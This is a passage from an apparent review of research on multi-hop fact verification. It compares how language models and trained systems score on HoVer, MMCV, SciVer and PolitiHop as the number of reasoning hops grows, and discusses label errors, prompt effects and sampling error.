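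In one of the faulty cases, the four-hop claim was that the ghost town of Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. A correct program would find the city by the turnpike and then check whether Emery is near it. Codex's program instead looked for a city near Emery and then checked whether that city was near the one by the turnpike. The claim was harder to split into steps than one with fewer hops, although its facts were no harder to read.

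HoVer's claims usually spell out the steps in their wording, which makes them easier to split. Pan and colleagues contrast them with the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop. A checker has to work out that it needs to know when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and Codex struggled to write programs for claims like that.

### Later comparisons weaken the case for splitting

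With a stronger planner, the advantage of splitting claims almost disappeared. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reran ProgramFC with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the programs and FLAN-T5 still reading the evidence, which mixed the gold documents with others from a search. FLAN-T5 scored 77.6, 66.8 and 63.2 at two, three and four hops when it judged whole claims, and 70.7, 65.5 and 63.8 when it executed five programs. Splitting lowered the score by almost seven points at two hops and raised it by less than one at four. The whole-claim prompt contained five documents rather than ProgramFC's usual ten, so less distracting text may explain part of the difference.

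Jeon and Lee's own system, GraphCheck, can go wrong when the evidence is incomplete. It breaks a claim into small facts and tries to identify the people and things that the claim describes but doesn't name. If there are several to identify, it can try them in different orders. It returns "supported" only if there is at least one order in which every fact passes. With a single order, this is the conjunction model, which rejects more true claims as parts are added.

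In the open-book setting, failing to retrieve one article can lead to a true part of a claim being rejected, and the whole claim with it. GraphCheck with a single order scored 52.5 at four hops, well below the 59.7 that FLAN-T5 scored on whole claims. Jeon and Lee then added a first stage that accepts any claim FLAN-T5 classifies as supported when given the whole claim, and splits only the rest. This raised the score to 62.4. When the gold documents were provided, the first stage made almost no difference (64.0 with it and 64.3 without), which is consistent with missing evidence having caused the false rejections.

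Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, argue that splitting a claim introduces errors. One of their examples is a claim about the actor who starred in the film *East/West*, Oleg Menshikov. A system that split the claim took the description to mean a man called John Hanson, and everything it checked afterwards was about the wrong person. Their system keeps the claim whole. It condenses the search results into a paragraph about the claim, gives a verdict, and reconsiders the verdict if the model's stated confidence is low.

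Sun and colleagues mainly compared their method with BiDeV, a 2025 system in which several copies of a language model clarify vague descriptions, filter the evidence and check the parts of the claim. With DeepSeek-Coder as the model and evidence from a search, their method scored 61.0 on four-hop claims, against 58.9 for BiDeV and 56.4 for ProgramFC.

Their ablations suggest that cleaner evidence and a second look at uncertain verdicts mattered more than whether the system split the claim. Without the condensing step, the whole-claim system's four-hop score fell to 57.5, below BiDeV's. With another model, Qwen3-32B, and no second look, the whole-claim system scored lower than BiDeV at two and three hops and almost the same at four.

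Differences between papers can be larger than any of these effects. On whole two-hop claims with the gold evidence present, FLAN-T5 scored 73.7 in Pan and colleagues' tests, 77.6 in Jeon and Lee's, and 64.2 in *ReflectFact*. Differences in prompts, extra documents and model size could all contribute to this 13-point spread. DeBERTaV3-NLI scored 60.5 at four hops in Pan and colleagues' tests and 51.7 in *ReflectFact*, perhaps because the training differed. Comparisons are therefore much more reliable within a paper than between papers.

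### Checking each step

*ReflectFact* (August 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison with gold evidence. Its system, also called ReflectFact, uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so these new results describe an old model. The system first finds descriptions used in place of names, asks who or what each one refers to, and puts the name into the claim. It then turns the rewritten claim into sub-questions, answers them from the evidence, and combines the answers into a verdict.

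| Macro-F1, gold evidence | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole claim | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 | 80.10 | 72.11 |
| Qwen3, whole claim | 76.09 | 74.48 | 59.74 | 79.61 | 73.04 |
| HiSS | 75.45 | 65.10 | 66.02 | 82.28 | 74.91 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.33 | 67.84 | 67.31 | 82.81 | 75.10 |
| BiDeV | 80.08 | 74.57 | 69.95 | 83.48 | 76.38 |
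| ReflectFact | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | 86.68 | 80.55 |

HiSS, Factcheck-GPT, BiDeV and ReflectFact all split claims and use GPT-4o-mini here. On HoVer, HiSS and Factcheck-GPT did worse than GPT-4o-mini on whole claims at every hop count, so splitting alone didn't help. BiDeV and ReflectFact, which also replace descriptions with names, did better. All four beat the whole-claim prompt on EX-FEVER, a 2023 dataset of claims built from two or three linked Wikipedia articles. *ReflectFact* excludes EX-FEVER's "not enough information" claims, leaving 4,071.

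HoVer's writers added hops by replacing names with descriptions. Putting a name back removes the hop, but it can also remove the error that makes a claim false. For example, one claim referred to *War Dogs*, a 2016 film, only as "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". A system that replaces this description with the title removes the wrong year, so the false claim looks true.

The system therefore has a reflection check for steps such as finding a description or drawing the final conclusion. It shows the model the input and output of the step, explains that the step is part of a fact-check, and asks it to identify any inconsistency. If the model finds one, it redoes the step.

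A separate check looks for answers that come from the model's memory instead of the evidence. The model answers each sub-question once with the evidence and once without it. If the answers match, the model must answer again and quote the supporting passage. The answers often match simply because both are right, so the check also flags many sound answers and adds computation.

Removing the reflection check lowered HoVer scores by 2.7 points at two hops, 3.1 at three and 3.8 at four. Removing the memory check lowered them by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 points. Both checks seem to help slightly more on claims with more hops, as expected if they stop early errors from spreading. The trend is tentative because the effects grew by only 1.1 and 0.6 points between two and four hops.

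*ReflectFact* concludes that its system's advantage grows with the number of hops, but its HoVer scores for GPT-4o-mini don't support this. The gain over the whole-claim prompt was 6.6 points at two hops, 3.8 at three and 4.9 at four. Between two and four hops, the full system's score fell by 9.6 points, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o-mini alone. On EX-FEVER, the gain did grow, from 6.6 points to 8.4.

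The EX-FEVER results also show that hop counts are hard to compare across benchmarks. From two hops to three, GPT-4o-mini's score fell 8.0 points on EX-FEVER and 3.6 on HoVer. The set-up matters as much on EX-FEVER as it does on HoVer. When the gold documents were present, Jeon and Lee's FLAN-T5 scored 89.0 on whole two-hop claims and 84.8 on whole three-hop claims. Both scores are higher than ReflectFact's, even though FLAN-T5 is a much older model and the claims were not split.

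An analysis of 40 ReflectFact errors attributed 33 to factual hallucination, four to logical mistakes and three to omitted thoughts. The hallucinations arose mainly when the model was answering sub-questions, even though it had been given the right evidence. ProgramFC's four-hop errors came mostly from faulty plans, so the main source of error may have shifted from planning to reading the evidence. But the ReflectFact sample is small, mixes hop counts and uses different error categories from ProgramFC's.

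More steps also give a model more chances to go wrong. In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B list the facts it took from the evidence and the conclusions it drew from them. On EX-FEVER, accuracy rose and then fell as the lists got longer, and claims with fewer hops did better with shorter lists. The longer lists may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more when a claim confuses it. Bu and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for correct verdicts, lists of moderate length, and relying on more facts than conclusions. They report that it outperformed strong baselines on both datasets.

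### Systems trained on HoVer barely fall

The decline looks very different when a system has learned from HoVer itself. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, describe SR-MFV, which searches in rounds. It links the words of the claim and the evidence found so far in a graph, and uses the graph to choose the next search. It then reads the evidence cumulatively, adding one sentence at a time. They compared it with several other trained systems:

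| Accuracy, retrieved evidence | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Change from 2 to 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-MFV | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.4% | −0.7 points |
| SAGP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 76.0% | −1.9 points |
| CO-GAT | 77.9% | 76.4% | 75.1% | −2.7 points |
| EvidenceNet | 74.0% | 73.2% | 72.5% | −1.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 71.7% | 70.3% | −2.6 points |

DeBERTa's accuracy with retrieved evidence fell 2.6 points between two hops and four. In Pan and colleagues' test with gold evidence, the macro-F1 of DeBERTaV3-NLI, a related model given only 20 HoVer examples, fell 16.7 points. The different metrics and evidence mean that the score levels aren't comparable. Still, it is surprising that scores fell less with retrieved evidence, since having to search should make longer claims harder.

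Trained systems may have learned shortcuts in HoVer. BERT could classify 64% of four-hop claims correctly from the wording alone, and a model that has seen only 20 examples has less chance to learn such cues. An ablation of SR-MFV also suggests shortcuts. When Zheng and colleagues replaced its rounds of search with a single search, four-hop accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.4%. A single search often misses articles that a four-hop claim describes without naming, so many of the verdicts probably didn't depend on having all the evidence.

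Training can also teach useful skills, such as how to parse a long claim or how strictly to interpret "supported". Seo and colleagues tested this without using HoVer's training claims. They had a large Llama model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it, find the answer in another article, and repeat. The model then combined the facts into statements. The researchers made unsupported versions by removing some of the source documents or changing details in the statements.

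An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 57,000 ordinary inference examples scored a macro-F1 of 75.6 on a cleaned sample of HoVer. Another copy, trained on the same examples plus 25,200 synthetic multi-hop ones, scored 81.0. On a group of eleven mostly simpler benchmarks, the added examples raised the score by only 0.3 points. The synthetic claims were produced by a different process from HoVer's, so the model is unlikely to have gained 5.4 points just by learning HoVer's cues.

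MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter model built for fact verification, scored 74.9 on the same sample. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 85.3 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Writing out its steps made little difference to the model with synthetic training, which scored 84.3 on HoVer with a chain of thought and 83.9 with a direct answer. Seo and colleagues didn't divide these scores by hop count, so it is unclear whether training on synthetic data would reduce the drop in accuracy as the number of hops grows.

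### How well the guessing formula fits

The guessing model's accuracy is (1 + pⁿ)/2, where *p* is the per-step reliability, so a two-hop score *A* gives a direct prediction for four hops:

four-hop accuracy = (1 + (2A − 1)²)/2

GPT-4o-mini's 76.7 at two hops implies a per-step reliability of 0.73 and a four-hop score of 64.3. The table compares the predictions with observed scores, treating macro-F1 as a rough measure of accuracy:

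| System | 2 hops, observed | 3 hops, predicted | 3 hops, observed | 4 hops, predicted | 4 hops, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole claim | 76.7 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3, whole claim | 76.1 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI, whole claim (2023) | 77.2 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| ProgramFC (2023) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
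| SR-MFV, trained on HoVer | 79.1 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 66.9 | 78.4 |

At four hops, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.6 points higher than predicted, and DeBERTaV3-NLI scored 4.3 points lower. Sampling error could explain much of either gap. HoVer has just over a thousand claims at two hops and at four, so each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points. The prediction is based on the two-hop score and so has sampling error too, which makes the margin on the difference between predicted and observed scores about four points. The true margin should be somewhat wider, because many HoVer claims are variants of one another.

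GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 provide a better test because *ReflectFact* ran both on the same claims. Their scores were less than a point apart at two hops and within 1.4 points at three, but nine points apart at four. A formula that starts from the two-hop score must predict almost the same four-hop score for both. Qwen3's results are especially hard to explain with a constant per-step reliability, since its score fell 1.6 points from two hops to three and 14.7 points from three to four.

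ProgramFC and ReflectFact came close to the prediction at three hops and within four points of it at four hops. That would make sense, since both check claims in steps. But a few systems with errors of this size aren't enough to establish the pattern. Close agreement wouldn't confirm the model's assumptions either, because the effects of spreading errors and clustered failures can cancel out.

Only SR-MFV clearly beat the prediction, by 11.5 points at four hops. It probably reached many verdicts without completing all the steps. The only other explanation is that its steps became much more reliable on longer claims, which is unlikely.

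When a model falls short of the prediction, part of the gap may come from measuring macro-F1 instead of accuracy. On a balanced set, a model that accepts 30% of true claims and rejects 95% of false ones has an accuracy of 62.5% but a macro-F1 of only 58.1. A growing tendency to answer "not supported" could therefore lower DeBERTaV3-NLI's macro-F1 by several points more than its accuracy. Pan and colleagues and *ReflectFact* report only macro-F1 at each hop count, so it is unclear whether this happened.

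### Wrong labels and unclear instructions

Some of the apparent errors come from ambiguous claims. Seo and colleagues' label check included 300 HoVer claims, half supported and half not. They had already used a language model to filter out statements that looked ambiguous or unverifiable, but their annotators still found 19 of the 300 (about 6%) ambiguous. The annotators closely examined only claims where a model had disagreed with the label and automated judges had found its reasoning sound, so they will have missed some problems.

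Cleaning all fourteen benchmarks changed the ranking of similar models. Among nine systems, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, o1 rose from third to second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. On the ambiguous items alone, o1 scored 9.4 without worked examples, lower than a small Llama model at 13.5. These scores are low partly because the researchers selected items on which models disagreed with the labels, but they show that a model can rise in the rankings by agreeing with doubtful labels.

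In the paper's detailed breakdown, cleaning the HoVer claims raised the score of o1 with worked examples from 85.0 to 87.9 and MiniCheck's from 75.2 to 76.8. The paper's main comparison gives lower scores for the cleaned claims, 85.3 for o1 and 74.9 for MiniCheck. This difference of two or three points between the tables is another reason not to read much into small gaps.

The prompt mattered even more than the labels for some models. GPT-4o scored 78.2 on the cleaned HoVer claims with instructions alone and 85.4 with nine worked examples, none of which came from HoVer. That 7.2-point gain is almost as large as GPT-4o-mini's decline from two hops to four. Some of a prompted model's errors must therefore come from uncertainty about what counts as support. Nobody has shown whether such errors are more common at four hops, but longer claims contain more details on which strict and lenient readers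 could disagree.

Other fact-checking datasets have similar problems. In *MERMAID*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 166 cases from three such datasets in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini disagreed with the label, and they agreed with the model in about half.

### What is known about newer models

HoVer verdict scores for each hop count do not appear to exist for the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they measured search rather than verdicts. The newest model with such scores published seems to be GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, which Cao and colleagues tested in their MERMAID system.

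MERMAID first extracts the people, things and relationships in a claim. A second agent then alternates between reasoning and searching for up to five steps, and stores what it finds for use on later claims. With this method, GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 was 72 at two hops, 59 at three and 62 at four, while GPT-4o's was 71, 56 and 63. Both models scored lowest at three hops, but if errors simply accumulated with each hop, they would have scored lowest at four.

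The samples were too small to show whether the dip is real. Cao and colleagues drew 100 HoVer claims in total, divided among the hop counts, and even 100 claims at each hop count would give a standard error of about five points. The system also had to find its own evidence, so its scores are a poor measure of how well GPT-5-mini combines facts once it has them. The memory of earlier claims raised the overall HoVer score from 61 to 63 and reduced the number of searches by 38%.

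In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from 2025 but did not separate the results by hop count. They drew 200 claims from HoVer and 200 from FEVEROUS, a related Wikipedia benchmark, and added harder rewrites of some of the easy claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 66.5%, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 65.0%. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 34.7%.

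Those figures are poor evidence about reasoning. Each model saw only the title and short preview of the top result from one Google search on the full claim, which can't contain all the facts needed to check most multi-hop claims. The Claude models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing between two verdicts, so they may often have declined to choose either one. In Seo and colleagues' test, which supplied the relevant documents with each claim, o1 scored more than 20 points higher than any model Lin and colleagues tested, if macro-F1 and accuracy are roughly comparable.

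Even with gold evidence, HoVer may not reveal a decline in the best current models' accuracy as the number of hops grows. By the guessing formula, a model with a per-step reliability of 0.98 loses only 1.9 points from two hops to four. If one label in ten were wrong, the measured loss would shrink to 1.5 points, about one standard error on HoVer's development set.

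## MMCV: claims that combine text, images and tables

HoVer uses only text as evidence, and its claims start at two hops. MMCV, the benchmark introduced in *Piecing It All Together*, adds images and tables, and its claims have one to four hops. Each hop is one piece of evidence, which can be a paragraph, an image or a table. The researchers concluded that claims get harder as the number of hops rises, but their scores for three models from 2023 and 2024 only partly support this.

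### How a language model wrote the claims

The claims started as questions from *MultiModalQA* (2021), a set of 29,918 questions built from Wikipedia tables and from images and paragraphs about the people and things in those tables. One question is whether Adam Kennedy or another player had fewer runs batted in for the Anaheim Angels in 2004. The other player is described only by the red stripe on his trousers, the red logo on his shirt and his blue helmet, so a reader has to identify him from a photograph before comparing the totals.

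A language model turned each question and its correct answer into a claim, which automatically received the label "support". If the answer involved several Wikipedia entities, the model replaced an entity's name with a description from its Wikipedia article, as HoVer's workers had done by hand. A language model then checked each draft for fluency, correctness and clarity and sent weak ones back for revision. Another check compared the claim with full Wikipedia articles.

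A language model produced the false claims by changing a word, a name or a date. The paper's example is a claim about visitors to the Eiffel Tower. In the false versions, the tower houses millions of residents, the Colosseum is in Paris, and the tower dates from 2050. A reader can reject all three without any evidence. Finally, people scored every claim for fluency, correctness and clarity, and rewrote those with low scores.

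Some incorrect labels remain in MMCV. One claim, labeled "support", says that Stoke City won promotion to the top level of English football in 2018, but evidence printed elsewhere in *Piecing It All Together* lists Stoke among the clubs relegated that year. A four-hop claim that the Argentine Naval Prefecture's CASA C-212 aircraft have propellers is labeled "refute", although the C-212 is a turboprop and has them.

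The hop count is also only a rough guide to the number of inferences. One three-hop claim is that the Green Bay Packers took part in Super Bowl I and had a 2013 game against the Giants at MetLife Stadium. The evidence is a table and two paragraphs about Super Bowl I. Because the claim includes the team's name, a checker can verify the two facts in either order. But for a two-hop claim about a racing driver "seen signing autographs outside", the checker must recognize the driver before looking up his points.

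### Scores from one hop to four

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model. They gave each model either the gold evidence, a setting that they call "open-book", or no evidence at all. These results are now history:

| Macro-F1 | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gold evidence | 71.8 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 61.4 |
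| GPT-4o, no evidence | 71.8 | 60.7 | 56.2 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, gold evidence | 79.2 | 71.7 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no evidence | 70.2 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA, gold evidence | 57.2 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| LLaVA, no evidence | 63.6 | 63.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

With gold evidence, GPT-4o and Gemini got worse up to three hops and then improved at four. LLaVA improved at every step.

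The rise in accuracy from three hops to four could be chance. MMCV has 804 three-hop claims but only 396 four-hop claims, so the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about six points. GPT-4o's rise of 5.3 points and Gemini's of 1.1 are both within that margin. The falls from one hop to two are much too large to be chance, since MMCV has 5,884 one-hop claims and 8,485 two-hop claims. LLaVA's rise of nine points from one hop to four is also too large to be sampling error.

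The share of "support" labels falls as hops are added, but this doesn't explain the shapes of the curves. The researchers also reported macro-recall, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, which doesn't depend on how many claims there are of each kind. It follows the same pattern. From one hop to four, macro-recall was 73, 63, 59 and 62 for GPT-4o, 79, 72, 66 and 67 for Gemini, and 60, 62, 65 and 67 for LLaVA.

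The mix of evidence is a more plausible cause of the early falls:

| Hops | Paragraphs per claim | Images per claim | Tables per claim | Average claim length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 26.2 |

From one hop to two, the number of tables per claim more than triples while the number of images barely changes, so the first fall in performance may partly reflect trouble with tables. From two hops to three, the number of images more than doubles while the number of tables stays the same, so the second fall may partly reflect trouble with images. But four-hop claims have even more images, so the mix of evidence can't explain why performance rises again unless those images are easier to use. Claim length matters less than in HoVer, because MMCV's claims hardly grow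 after two hops.

The kind of image question can matter more than the number of images. In *CrossModalQA*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the gold text and images for 1,863 questions. It correctly answered 77% of the questions that required identifying something from its appearance and then looking up a fact, but only 29% of those that required comparing a set of images. Questions about sets of images were more concentrated at two and three hops than other types, so a curve of accuracy by hop count would partly reflect the type of question. MMCV's scores aren't broken down by type of question or evidence, so it's unclear how much this affected them. *OMHBench* (2025) addresses the problem by controlling the reasoning paths in questions that combine text, images and speech.

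### Verdicts that did not depend on the evidence

Giving GPT-4o the gold evidence changed its score by less than 0.2 points at every hop count. Either the model made almost no use of the evidence, or a fault in the experiment kept the evidence from reaching it. GPT-4o can use this kind of evidence, since gold text and images raised its share of exactly correct answers from 24% to 66% in Cai and colleagues' test.

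The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to give a verdict first, then an explanation, then a confidence level. A model that writes in that order gives its verdict before working through the evidence, so the explanation can only justify a verdict already given. GPT-4o also seems to have favoured one verdict. At two hops, its macro-precision was 68.0 and its macro-recall 63.2. If it gave a verdict on every claim, those averages imply that it was right on about 89% of one kind of claim, true or false, and only about 37% of the other. The averages don't show which kind it favoured.

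The guessing formula, applied to GPT-4o's one-hop score, predicts 59.5 at two hops and 54.1 at three, close to the observed 60.5 and 56.1. But GPT-4o scored the same without any evidence, so occasional errors in reading each piece of evidence can't explain the decline, despite the close fit.

Gold evidence raised Gemini's score by 7 to 10 points at each hop count. From one hop to four, its score fell 12.2 points with the evidence and 11.5 points without it, so longer claims were already harder to judge from memory and wording. Gemini may also have used the evidence less well on longer claims. The evidence closed 30% of the gap between its closed-book score and a perfect score at one hop, compared with 20% at four hops.

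LLaVA did worse with gold evidence than without it at one, two and three hops. Its best closed-book score, 66.8 at three hops, was the highest of any model at that hop count in this test. The researchers read 100 of its outputs and found that it often invented facts even when its verdict was correct, especially on claims with more hops. In one error, it accepted a false claim that an ice hockey team's logo contains a star, partly on the grounds that stars are common in college sports. The rise in LLaVA's score with hop count is therefore poor evidence that it could combine more facts.

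In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), every model tested was also less accurate at fact-checking when given text and a gold image than when given text alone.

The wording of some false claims probably revealed that they were false. One mentions a filmmaker "unknown for his collaboration with Walt Disney Studios" and an actor "infamous for his role in a drama". These odd phrases look like the result of reversing "known" and "famous", and a model could learn to label claims containing them as false without any information about the film.

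Gold evidence can also make a claim easier by removing one of its steps. Cai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o did slightly better on some questions with the gold images alone than with both images and text. Their explanation is that the image reveals what the model was supposed to identify by reasoning. The same could happen in MMCV when a model receives a photograph of someone the claim only describes.

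### Better prompts and human checkers

The researchers also tried three prompts meant to encourage reasoning, using 100 claims at each hop count. The first had the model write out a chain of thought, the second, called self-ask, had it ask and answer its own follow-up questions, and the third had it write a program of checks, as in ProgramFC, and use the program to guide its reasoning. Four people with experience in fact-checking research judged 50 claims at each hop count.

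| Macro-F1, gold evidence | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 80.4 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-ask | 77.4 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o, program | 80.6 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 1.5, chain of thought | 78.5 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.5, self-ask | 75.5 | 66.6 | 60.9 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 1.5, program | 74.9 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
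| Average of four people | 81.5 | 87.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |

With 100 claims, each model score has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points. At two hops, GPT-4o scored 23 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than with the original prompt. That gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, so the original score greatly understated what GPT-4o could do. Gemini's chain-of-thought scores were within four points of its original scores.

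The researchers concluded that programs work best at four hops and chains of thought at two and three. The four-hop evidence is weak, because programs beat self-ask by only 0.5 points for GPT-4o and 1.7 for Gemini.

All six combinations of model and prompt scored higher at four hops than at three, and so did all four people. These results aren't independent, because the models judged the same samples and the claims the people judged apparently came from those samples too. The four-hop claims may have been easier.

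Human scores peaked at two hops, where the average was six points higher than at one. People are unlikely to find two pieces of evidence easier to judge than one. With 50 claims, each is worth about two points, so a few unclear or mislabelled one-hop claims could account for the difference. People also scored about 18 points below perfect at one hop, where there is nothing to combine, and some of that shortfall probably comes from problems with the claims and labels.

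The paper reports that people scored 23.3% higher than the best model at three hops and 27.3% higher at four. These are relative differences between the best of the four people and the best model under the original prompt. At three hops, that model was LLaVA without evidence. The average person scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o with its best prompt at three hops, and 7 points higher at four.

### Confidence on longer claims

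The models usually stated a confidence of 90% to 100%, whatever the hop count. On one-hop and two-hop claims, several models were more accurate when they were more confident, but this relationship often weakened or reversed on three-hop and four-hop claims.

The reversal is less certain than the general overconfidence. The researchers sorted answers into ten confidence bands. If 90% of the answers to the 396 four-hop claims were in the top band, the other nine bands would have only about four answers each, and one or two lucky guesses could change the curve's slope. Wrong labels would also make a confident, correct model look overconfident.

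### Where newer models stand

No MMCV scores appear to exist for newer models. The closest substitute for claim verification is *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an expert-annotated benchmark of 3,000 claims about computer science papers. The evidence consists of paragraphs, charts and tables, each counted separately, as in MMCV. Accuracy fell consistently as the number of pieces of evidence rose.

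*SciVer* also separates two kinds of claim that a hop count mixes together. Parallel claims combine independent pieces of evidence, while in sequential claims each conclusion becomes a premise for the next step. Direct claims need one piece of information, and analytical claims also need expert knowledge. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, later tested newer models on the same four types:

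| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Parallel | Sequential | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 85 | 81 | 78 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 80 | 76 | 73 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 (tested 2026) | 75 | 67 | 57 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (tested 2026) | 79 | 65 | 66 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) | 81 | 67 | 72 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on *SciVer* claims | 85 | 81 | 85 | 86 |

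Every model without special training did best on direct claims. The effect of dependent steps on accuracy is less clear. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only about three points lower on sequential claims than on parallel ones, a difference within sampling error, and Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on sequential claims. The human scores come from only ten claims of each type.

Many errors had little to do with combining facts. Wang and colleagues examined 100 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from January 2025. They attributed 32% to missing relevant information, 21% to misreading a chart or table, and 17% to failures in multi-step reasoning. Giving the model only the gold evidence raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.3%.

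GPT-5.4's low scores may understate its ability to verify claims. It is newer than o4-mini but scored 21 points lower on sequential claims. Zhou and colleagues told the models to reject a claim if there was any inconsistency, missing evidence or ambiguity. A model that applied this instruction literally would reject many true claims, especially those with more parts to check. Separate scores for true and false claims would test that explanation, but the paper gives only overall accuracy. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

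The trained Qwen model did as well on sequential claims as on direct ones, much as the accuracy of systems trained on HoVer barely fell as the number of hops grew. The training may have taught it to read charts and follow steps, or to recognize how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. The model may also have been tested on some of the claims it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues list 2,000 *SciVer* claims for training and 2,000 for testing, but the benchmark has only 3,000. However, their percentages fit a test set of about 1,000, so the two sets may have been separate.

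Results from question answering also suggest that accuracy need not fall steadily as the number of hops grows. In one set of results from *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 47.9 at one hop, 29.5 at two, 34.2 at three and 29.2 at four or more. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 28.7 at one hop, 17.6 at two and 24.3 at four or more.

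## Counting hops in claims that were not built to have them

HoVer's workers and MMCV's language model added hops on purpose, so the researchers knew each claim's hop count before they tested any model. Ordinary claims, such as those in a politician's speech or a chatbot's summary of a document, come without a hop count, so researchers who want one have to work it out afterwards. They have done this by hand for political claims and with a language model for machine-written sentences.

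### Evidence sets for political claims

In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) built PolitiHop from 500 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Each claim comes with PolitiFact's article about it, and the articles average 28 sentences. Annotators picked out sentences that together were enough to settle the claim, each following from the one before, and labelled the claim true, half-true or false. The number of sentences in this evidence set is the closest thing PolitiHop has to a hop count.

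One claim can have several evidence sets. For example, a viral image claimed that 20 million Chinese people had converted to Islam after it was proven that the coronavirus doesn't affect Muslims. PolitiFact's article gives two separate reasons to reject the claim. The video offered as proof was online by May 2019, months before the outbreak, and Muslims can catch the virus, which was already spreading in Iran. Annotators marked two evidence sets in the article. A claim has no single hop count when its evidence sets differ in size.

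PolitiHop's evidence sets average 2.6 sentences in the training data and 2.9 in the test data. Only 24.8% of its claims need just one sentence, compared with 83.2% of FEVER's, so by this measure most of PolitiHop's political claims are multi-hop.

However, people often disagree about which sentences belong in a set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two annotators was 0.64 on the verdicts but only 0.44 on the sentences. They agreed less on longer articles, which had more sets and more sentences per set, so the hop counts are probably least reliable for the claims with the most hops.

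A sentence in the article also isn't always a step the model has to reason through. The coronavirus article states outright that Muslims are not immune. The journalist has already done the reasoning, so a model that finds this sentence can reject the claim without a chain of inferences.

Counting the parts of a claim gives very different results from counting the sentences in its evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes 399 complex claims that split into 1,169 sub-claims, about three each. But in two other datasets, only 5.4% and 4.0% of the claims examined were complex.

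The parts may also be mostly independent. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split real claims into sub-claims and marked which ones depended on others. Removing these dependencies lowered macro-F1 by 2.3 points on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and 1.5 points on claims from PolitiFact. Not splitting the claims lowered it by 9.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. GPT-3.5 is an old model and may have marked the dependencies badly, so this is weak evidence.

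### Larger evidence sets are harder to find

Ostrowski and colleagues mainly compared two small models. BERT scored each sentence of the article separately, while Transformer-XH added layers that passed information between sentences, and each layer counted as a hop. Always answering "false" would have gotten 75% of the test verdicts right. With the full articles and the most useful training data, BERT got 79.5% right and Transformer-XH got 80.5%, a difference of two claims.

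They also compared results by the size of the evidence set. For this test, they replaced the irrelevant sentences with ones from other articles that mentioned the same people or places:

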